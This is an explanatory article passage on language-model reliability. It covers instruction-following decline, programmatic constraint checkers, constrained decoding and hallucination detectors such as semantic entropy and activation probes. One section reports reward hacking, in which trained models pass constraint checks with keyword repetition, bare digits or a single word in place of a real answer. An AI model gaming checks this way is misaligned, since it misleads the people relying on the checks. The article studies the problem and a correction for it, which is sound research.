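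This was one of 50 well-known findings that the two Stanford researchers retested on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, including the one on references. Another 34% had weakened, including those on hallucinations in niche subjects, invented software package names and failures to follow instructions over several turns. The trends show that newer models do better, but they can't explain why, since developers changed many things between releases.

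Rare errors can still add up. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 non-existent references. This count is observational, so it depends on which models the papers' authors used.

A model may also answer the same easy question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested this at Google with 544 simple prompts in families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. But on average, they were consistently right across repeated attempts and all four variants for only 85.8% of families. The best result was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot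 at over 92 percent*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The experiment shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will be right next time, even when the question is easy. Its figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it, and they favoured failures that looked absurd. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception rather than invented facts.

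### When instructions multiply

Instructions have their own version of this problem. Suppose a prompt contains ten constraints and a model meets each of them 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that an output meets all ten is

0.95 × 0.95 × ... × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about four in ten outputs break at least one constraint, even though the model looks reliable on each constraint individually. To meet all ten in 95% of outputs, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

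Real failures may not be independent. If each of ten constraints is broken in 5% of outputs, the share of fully compliant outputs could range from 50%, if no output breaks more than one constraint, to 95%, if the same outputs break all ten. In *Curse of Instructions*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to ten verifiable constraints and found that multiplying the individual success rates predicted the overall rate well. GPT-4o met all ten constraints in 15% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 44%. If all constraints were equally hard, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 83% and 92% on each one.

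Multiplication is only part of the explanation, because the models also became worse at each constraint as the number of constraints grew. IFScale, a test from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), gives models up to 500 instructions. The models write a business report, and each instruction requires them to include a particular keyword. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them.

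Some reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, followed nearly all the instructions until the number passed a hundred or more, and then their accuracy fell. Other models declined steadily as the list grew, and some lost most of their accuracy early. Models also tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones.

Because the task stayed the same, there is good evidence that adding instructions caused each model's decline. However, 500 keywords also require a longer report, so the experiment doesn't separate the difficulty of tracking many instructions from the difficulty of fitting them all in. Including a keyword is also much easier than obeying a ban on recommendations. Developers have replaced the models in both studies, so the numbers are out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model that sometimes fails.

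### Instructions in long conversations

A chat user may state a rule once and expect the model to follow it for an hour. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real users' chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". The simulated users asked the same sequences of questions in every condition, and only the constraints and their timing differed. A judge model decided whether each response met every constraint that applied at that point. The researchers tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but none of the largest commercial models.

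| Constraints during the conversation | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% exaggerates the effect of conversation length, because the first turn had one constraint and the last had three. In a fairer comparison, between the two conditions with three constraints after all three were in force, accuracy was lower when the constraints had arrived one at a time. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with later ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

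In another condition, a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns, and accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't by itself prevent a model from following an instruction it has just received. The age of the instruction seems to matter more, although accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start. This suggests that repeating an old instruction might help, but the experiment only introduced new ones.

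Some of the decline may have occurred because the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the instruction itself, when a conversation exceeded a model's input limit. This truncation can't explain the fall in the random mix, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

The judge model also made errors. In a separate trial, it rejected 11.5% of responses that met their constraint. If such errors are independent, it would reject about 31% of responses that meet three constraints. This may partly explain why the condition with three initial constraints had the lowest starting scores. However, a constant error rate wouldn't produce a steady decline in scores.

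Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of the 11 models. Its accuracy fell by no more than 12% with a single constraint, with replacements or with the random mix, but by 25% when it received three constraints at once and by 40% when they accumulated. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, so these results probably understate what its current models can do. Queen and Zou found that multi-turn failures have become less severe but still occur, which suggests that newer models still have the problem to a lesser degree.

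### Conflicting instructions and long reasoning

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simple formatting conflicts between the system message, which a developer writes, and the user's message. No output can satisfy both instructions if, for example, one requires all capitals and the other all lower case, so the test is whether the model follows the system message, which is supposed to take priority. The models didn't do so consistently. They often favoured a particular kind of constraint regardless of which message contained it.

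A program that tests for capitals will report a broken constraint without recording that the user had asked for lower case, so the checker needs both instructions and a rule for which one takes priority. In the library example, a request to include every figure from the report could conflict with the 100-word limit, and the resulting failure would be as much the council's fault as the model's.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning often reduced compliance with instructions. Reasoning sometimes helped with formatting or exact wording, but it also led models to miss simple constraints or add unrequested material. Since the model and the task stayed the same, the experiment shows that the reasoning prompt caused the drop. The proposed mechanism is that reasoning reduces the models' internal attention to the words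 of the constraint. This has weaker support, because the paper shows that attention often decreased during reasoning, not that the decrease caused the drop.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found a similar trade-off in mathematics problems with added constraints on the answer. Training models to reason at length often made them worse at following those constraints, particularly when the output was long. Repeating the constraints after the reasoning partly restored compliance but somewhat reduced mathematical accuracy.

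These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and even for those models the evidence was mixed, because some of the best performers on IFScale were reasoning models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning improved results on text and symbolic tasks much more than on visual ones. The text tasks include 52 prompts with strict prohibitions or formatting rules, but an improvement across the whole group doesn't show that reasoning helped with those prompts.

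## Checking instructions with programs

Whatever makes a model drop an instruction, a short program can often detect the failure at almost no cost.

### From an instruction to a set of tests

The checker starts by splitting the instruction into single constraints. The council's request contains a task, which is to summarise the library report, and three constraints: at most 100 words, three bullet points and no recommendations. The checker then turns each verifiable constraint into a test with its own settings, such as "word count, at most, 100". A small function takes the settings and the output and returns pass or fail.

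People who build test sets can split instructions by hand. InFoBench, an older collection that *LIFT* (2026) describes, breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements. In everyday use, a language model has to split them, and it can make mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) presents a system in which a model extracts the constraints and then has either a program or a judge model check each one. Of the 41 wrong verdicts the paper explains, the judge model made 16, and one came from a constraint the user never gave. The other 24 occurred because the model altered the output while copying it into the test, so the program checked the wrong text. Developers can avoid that error by having ordinary software copy the text instead.

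The splitting step must also record what each constraint applies to. *LIFT* distinguishes global constraints, which cover the whole output, from scoped ones, which cover part of it. If "at most 100 words" applied to each bullet point, the council's 118-word summary would almost certainly pass.

The whole summary has 118 words and three bullets, so it fails the word-count test and passes the bullet-count test. For "no recommendations", the closest simple test is to search for banned terms such as "should" and "recommend". This would miss recommendations phrased in other words and wrongly flag "the council rejected last year's recommendation".

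None of these tests covers the 23% or the 1911 date. If the council had added "use only numbers that appear in the report", a program could search the report for each number in the summary and flag any it didn't find. It would flag both, but it would also flag "25%" where the report has "a quarter".

Other constraints call for pattern matching. To check that dates are written like 2026-12-05, a program can look for four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. That pattern matches 2026-99-99 too, so a careful developer would also check that each date exists.

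If the summary goes straight into other software, the council might ask for JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. A parser first checks that the brackets, quotation marks and commas are correctly placed. A validator then compares the result with a schema, which lists the required fields and their types, such as a field called "bullets" that holds exactly three pieces of text. Three empty pieces of text would satisfy this schema unless it also set a minimum length.

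### IFEval's strict and loose scores

This way of testing models became popular with IFEval, the test set that Zhou and colleagues at Google published in 2023. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from the 25 types. Zhou and colleagues attached random constraints to simple tasks, used a model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the prompts by hand.

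The strict score applies each test to the model's exact output, so it can fail a response that follows the instructions. For example, if an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type prevent an exact match. An opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" can also make a correct response fail.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score. They remove the asterisks, the first line or the last line from each response, in every combination, which gives eight versions including the original. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it. With the loose score, the share of constraints GPT-4 met rose only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.4%.

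The loose score can also miss real failures, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If the last bullet in the library summary has at least 18 words, deleting it brings the total to 100 or fewer, so the summary passes the word limit. The original version passes the bullet count. The summary therefore passes both checks even though no single version has both three bullets and at most 100 words. A check before publication is safer if it ignores stray formatting marks but keeps every line.

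### Errors in the tests

Whether a text meets a word limit depends on how the program counts words. "The library's 24-hour drop-box isn't new" has six words if the program splits the text at spaces. It has ten if the program counts every unbroken run of letters or digits as a word, since "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". A summary of 97 words by the first method could break a 100-word limit by the second. The developer can state the counting rule in the prompt or ask for a slightly shorter text than the limit allows.

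*CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, includes a manual audit of 100 program verdicts. The human reviewer disagreed with eight, all cases where the program had rejected an acceptable output. About one in six of the program's 47 fails was therefore a false alarm. One cause was that the program's word list lacked some valid connecting words. The reviewer overturned none of the 53 passes, but a sample that small can't rule out a true error rate of around 5% among passes.

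Checkers that compare mathematical answers with a reference answer also err mostly by rejecting correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The review cites an audit in which four configurations accepted from 54% to 95% of the same set of equivalent answers, so much of a checker's error rate can come from its settings.

The test prompts may be faulty too. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flawed or ambiguous cases in IFEval and corrected them before running the experiments in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*.

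### Scores per constraint and per prompt

A model's score depends on whether one counts constraints or prompts. The per-constraint score is the share of all constraints the model meets, while the whole-prompt score is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. Under IFEval's strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints but met them all on only 76.9% of prompts.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that IFEval prompts average 1.54 constraints each. Multiplying the per-constraint success rates, as with the ten-constraint prompts, predicts a whole-prompt score of about 76%, close to the actual score.

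On longer lists, multiplying the pass rates for individual criteria can underestimate how often a response meets all of them. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, met 78% of the criteria in the AdvancedIF test but satisfied all of them in only 41% of responses. Multiplication would give about 22% with six criteria per prompt, so the failures must cluster in some of the responses.

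The council needs every constraint met, so the whole-prompt score is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a model. The per-constraint results are more useful for repairs because they show what to fix. The term "prompt-level" accuracy can be misleading, because Purpura and colleagues use it for the average share of constraints met, not the share of responses that meet every constraint.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

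By 2025, IFEval was nearly too easy for the best models. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in tests by Dong and colleagues, who then wrote nine variants of each prompt by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra constraint, or changing the task or a setting such as the word limit. GPT-5 passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of the prompts.

Random variation between answers explains only part of such a drop. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten attempts at the same prompt 85.6% of the time, but passed all ten different versions of a prompt only 71.0% of the time. In a pilot with a smaller model, changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many cases fail.

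Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types without learning to follow constraints in general. They built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts based on previously unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires every *n*th word to be in French, and another requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 29%, compared with 82% on IFEval.

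Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose challenging constraints, so some of the gap must come from their difficulty. A training experiment gives better evidence of narrow learning. Models trained on a constraint with one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included the lower range.

Scores have since risen sharply. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. These models don't lead most other current tests, so the ranking may understate what the strongest models can do. Because the constraint types have been public since 2025, a high score is no longer good evidence that a model can follow constraints it wasn't trained on.

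### Enforcing a format during generation

Constrained decoding also uses a program, but to enforce a format while the model is writing. Before each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones. If the output must be a JSON object and the model gives "Here" a probability of 60% and an opening brace 30%, the program rules out "Here" and the output starts with the brace. The output always fits the format unless it reaches a length limit and is cut off.

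The guarantee covers only the form, and it can make the content worse. Suppose the schema requires a number for the change in evening visits, but the library report doesn't give one. The model can't write "not stated", so it has to invent a figure. The developer should therefore allow an empty value.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the choice between valid answers. Suppose the schema allows only "no change" and "not stated", but the model would most likely write "no figure". The model starts with "no" 90% of the time and "not" 10% of the time. After "no", it gives "change" a probability of only 1%, and after "not", it gives "stated" 90%. As a complete answer, "not stated" is therefore ten times as likely as "no change" (9% against 0.9%). But both first words are allowed, so the model still starts with "no" 90% of the time and the software then forces "change", which makes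 the output usually false even though it is valid.

Having to keep to a format may also weaken a model's reasoning. Pyatkin and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Tam and colleagues that found this effect for format requirements in general, not only those that software enforces. A sensible precaution is to let the model reason in free text and apply the schema only to its final answer.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

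Developers also use these programs to train models. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the programs score each by the share of constraints it meets, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. But the programs don't test whether the response does the task. Three bullets reading "Visits", "Books" and "History" would meet all of the council's constraints. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

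In an example Pyatkin and colleagues reported in 2025, a prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The trained model's answer repeated the keywords over and over.

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues recorded how often leading models passed IFBench's tests and had three judge models rate, from 1 to 10, how well the responses answered the underlying request. Models that passed more tests tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, received a 9.33 for an explanation with no constraint attached. When it had to include exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the test but received a 2.

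Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody can write a good tiramisu recipe without repeating a word. The comparison between models also doesn't establish that training caused the drop. For that, Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared them before and after:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1 to 10) |
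|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Rewards from programs alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Rewards with the CALIF correction | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Response quality fell in every configuration when the training rewards came from programs alone. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered with the single word "config". Where training turned a failed test into a pass, the quality rating fell by 2.05 points on average.

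The proposed correction, CALIF, estimates whether a response still answers the request. Before training, the original model writes one response with the constraints and one without. The software then calculates how likely the original model would be to write each of them if it had received only the request, averaged over the tokens. These two values usually serve as the lower and upper bounds for that prompt. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

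| Likelihood given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Share of constraints met |
| Between the bounds | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the upper bound | Zero |

The upper bound is there because a model can also exploit a likelihood reward. When the reward simply increased with likelihood, one model's responses became full of repetition, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

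CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only about two-fifths of the gain in constraint satisfaction. It also improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three broader tests of instruction following, while training on programs alone did so in 14. This is good evidence that the correction works for small models. Larger models haven't been tested, and the quality ratings in the training experiments came from a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than from people.

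### Dividing the work with a judge model

Some instructions leave no trace in the output. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of "read each file individually", where the final text may be the same whether or not the model complied. A log of the files the model opened would be better evidence.

A system can combine programs with a judge model, which checks the constraints that require judgment. MOSAIC, the test set by Purpura and colleagues, has 21 constraints for business writing. Code checks 12 of them, including paragraph length, keywords, readability and JSON. GPT-4o mini judges the other nine, such as whether the tone is consistent and whether the text supports its claims.

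Both kinds of check produce a graded score, and MOSAIC counts a score of at least half as a pass. A response can therefore use two of five banned keywords and still pass, or pass the limit on sentence length when half its sentences are too long. Broken JSON can also receive partial credit.

This leniency shows in the results. Many prompts require the output both to be JSON, which must start with a brace or similar character, and to start with a special marker. Taken literally, these constraints conflict, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 99% on each, so at least one test must be looser than the wording of its constraint. Such scoring may be adequate for comparing models, but a check before publication should require full compliance.

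Combining code checks with a judge model also helps in training. In *VerIF*, a model trained with both scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench, a Chinese test with a wider range of constraints. Without the judge model, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59.0%. Without the code checks, the model scored 76% to 82% on IFEval and 70% to 73% on CFBench, depending on the variant.

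## Detectors built on the model's own answers, probabilities and activations

If the model guessed that evening visits rose by 23%, it may produce a different figure on a second attempt, it may have given "23" a low probability, or its activations may resemble those behind other guesses. These signs may help a program detect a guess, but no program can tell from the summary alone whether the figure is correct.

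The signs a checker can look for depend on its access to the model. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question several times. Some companies also return token probabilities to software developers, but usually only the company or someone running an open model can read the activations. *OpenHalDet* calls detectors with these three kinds of access black-box, gray-box and white-box, respectively.

### Comparing an answer with further answers

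*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a detector that needs only text. The model writes its main answer with randomness turned off, then answers the same prompt 20 more times with it turned on. The checker compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's risk score. In the library summary, the sentence about the 23% rise would score 0.85 if 17 of the 20 samples didn't support it and the other three did.

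Four other versions replace the yes-or-no question. One uses an entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text implies or contradicts another. Another turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same choices. A third measures how similar the sentence is to sentences in the samples. The simplest counts words across the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word, so a "23" that appears in none of the samples would give the sentence a high score.

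Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found at least one error in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Guessing would score 73%, while the word count scored 86% and the yes-or-no question 93%. On the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that weren't invented throughout, guessing would score 30% and the best version scored 53%.

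Current models get far fewer sentences wrong, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the detector's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Later detectors build on the same idea. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on how well the answers agree with one another and how well each fits the question. The paper reports an average confidence of over 90%, but that figure doesn't measure how often the classifier is right. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends the word-counting method by pooling words with very similar meanings, so that a sentence doesn't look suspicious merely for using a synonym.

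### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking the model for its confidence takes much less compute. *OpenHalDet* tests a version in which the model receives the question and its own answer, then rates its confidence that the answer is completely correct from 0 to 1. The risk score is one minus that rating. Across 17 datasets, the method's average AUROC was between 58% and 64%, depending on the model, which is only somewhat better than guessing.

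A related method, self-evaluation, prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to that verdict. This method averaged 67% to 72%. The model's probabilities may therefore indicate its errors better than the number it writes, although the two prompts also differ in other ways.

### Perplexity

If token probabilities are available, a checker can calculate how unexpected the model's own text was to it. The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

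perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_T) / T)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Averaging can hide a guess. If a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If one token, "23", had a probability of 12% instead, the perplexity would be only 1.23. A checker can use the least likely token instead of the average, though it may then flag a sentence for an unusual but harmless word. In the GPT-3 experiment, the least likely token was better at finding faulty sentences (88% against 83%), and the average was slightly better at finding sound ones.

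The probabilities should also come from the model that wrote the text. Manakul and colleagues checked GPT-3's sentences using the average token probability from another model, LLaMA 30B, and this method scored 75%, barely above guessing.

Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may give nearly all its probability to answers that mean Paris, but split it between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

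### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in their *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by measuring uncertainty over meanings. They studied what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that can change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

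The method starts by sampling ten answers to a question. An entailment model or a general language model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "The library opened in May 1911" implies "The library opened in 1911", but not the other way round, so these two go into separate groups. Finally, the checker computes the entropy over the groups:

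semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...)

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i, which the checker can compute from the token probabilities. A text-only version instead uses the share of answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose the model answers ten times how much evening visits rose. Five answers amount to 23%, three to 17% and two to 31%. The entropy is

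−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

(A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms.) Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0 even if they are all wrong, so the detector doesn't flag them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

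Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79% across six open models and five sets of questions, compared with 69% for both entropy over wordings and a probe. These tests counted all wrong answers as errors, including consistent ones that the method isn't meant to catch, so its AUROC for confabulations alone is probably higher.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ by covering different subjects. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

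The grouping step can cause errors. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that grouping can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the software compares each new answer with the first member of each group, and the entailment model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three answers share a group and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C forms its own group and the entropy is 0.64.

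Li and Du instead let each answer belong partly to several groups. They report more stable results on question answering, particularly with few samples.

### Answering twice and abstaining

With only two samples, the same idea reduces to answering if the two agree and abstaining otherwise. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each of four frontier models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer.

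| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The arrows run from ordinary answering to the two-answer rule. For the last column, the prompt also stated the grading rule, under which a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns. (The paper doesn't list the percentages of wrong answers, but they follow from the difference between the scores with and without this penalty.)

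The rule caught about two-thirds of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only about a third of Claude's. It also withheld 8% to 27% of the correct answers. It missed many errors because the model had given the same wrong answer twice. About a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong, as were 37% of Claude's. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so two matching answers would probably be stronger evidence of correctness on everyday questions.

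Every model's score also rose at stated penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining can't raise the score, the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

For some models, stating the penalty in the prompt helped as much as answering twice. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Answering twice without mentioning the penalty raised the score to 0.21. For GPT-5, answering twice was clearly better (0.28 against 0.18). A developer could therefore try stating the penalty first, since it adds almost no computation.

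### Training a probe

A probe works from the activations. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

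To find the weights, a developer collects many outputs, labels each as sound or faulty, and records the activations. Training then adjusts w and b until the faulty outputs tend to score high and the sound ones low. The labels are necessary because the developer can't tell from the activations alone which pattern goes with an error.

Some methods are designed to work without labels. CCS, for example, looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its opposite receive opposite scores. It averaged only 57% to 60% in *OpenHalDet*, and the researchers still needed labels to decide which end of the scale meant "false".

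A probe can also fail on material unlike its training examples. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the probe performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained on labelled errors.

### Flagging invented names during generation

Most probes score a short answer as a whole. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token of a long answer while the model is writing it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because software can identify exactly where an entity starts and ends, whereas a claim may not be clear until the end of the sentence.

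For training data, the researchers asked several open models for long, detailed answers on subjects including medicine, law and biography. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them but also labelled 16% of the unchanged entities as unsupported.

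Often only part of an entity is wrong. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the correct year is 2001, the first tokens of the phrase are right. Training therefore pushes the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a false entity and a low score to every token in a true one. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 87%, while perplexity and a version of semantic entropy both had 71%. A stronger version of the probe, which also trains LoRA adapters (small additions to the model's own layers), reached 90%. The adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions kept this change small with little loss of accuracy.

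At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct entities, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If 5% of the entities in a text were invented, only about 27% of the probe's flags would be right. In a test on SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues also made Llama stop and abstain whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes aren't yet reliable enough for production.

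These probes also target invented entities, so they can miss a false claim about real ones, such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", although they sometimes flag whole phrases. And because the labels record what a web search supports, the probes are not trained to flag the library's opening date, which is true but missing from the council's report.

Probes trained only on trivia questions scored about ten points lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many questions they were trained on. The probes trained on long answers did almost as well on trivia as those trained on it. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the token-by-token approach but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. It reports that this network detects hallucinations better than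 linear probes do.

### Sixteen detectors on the same outputs

Most of these results come from the people who invented each method, testing it on their own choice of models and questions. *OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, compares 16 detectors on the same outputs. Eight of its 17 datasets cover question answering, and the rest cover summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use, reading in several languages and answers based on retrieved documents. The four main models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, where "B" means billions of parameters.

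GPT-4o-mini compared each output with reference answers and labelled it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Any mistakes in its labels would affect all the scores. The comparison of detectors leaves out abstentions. Detectors that need training were trained on 60% of each dataset, and those that need samples all used the same five.

These are the AUROCs of eight of the detectors on Llama 3.1 8B:

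| Detector | Access | Questions | Summaries | Tool use | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 68% | 56% | 54% | 64% |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Text | 74% | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 76% | 64% | 83% | 73% |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 72% | 64% | 63% | 70% |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 63% | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| SAPLMA, a probe | Activations | 81% | 67% | 93% | 78% |
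| PRISM, a probe | Activations | 82% | 68% | 87% | 78% |
| CCS | Activations | 56% | 54% | 53% | 57% |

The best probes have the highest scores in this table, but access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, text, probability and activation methods averaged 66.1%, 66.5% and 65.9%. Individual activation methods ranged from 57% for CCS to 75% for a probe called MIND.

The ranking also changes with the task and the model. Probes were best at spotting wrong tool calls on all four models, with top scores of 88% to 93%. But a method based on the probabilities of several samples did best on mathematics with Qwen3 14B, and a similar method did best on the multilingual questions with Llama 3.2 3B. On summaries, the highest score with any of the four models was 69.98%, from the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, which uses only text. The council's task is a summary, so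 these detectors may not work well for it.

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the same datasets as the test. To get the same benefit, a council would need labelled summaries like its own.

Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, averaging 58% to 62%. This was partly due to the implementation, which used five samples instead of ten and a different entailment model from some earlier versions. A crude measure of word overlap did better on the same five samples with all four models, which suggests that the samples contained useful information that the grouping step lost. Grouping is especially hard for mathematics and code, where two long solutions can reach the same result without implying each other sentence by sentence. Semantic entropy scored 71% to 79% on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions that Farquhar and colleagues also used, so the method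 seems to suit short answers and transfer badly to other tasks.

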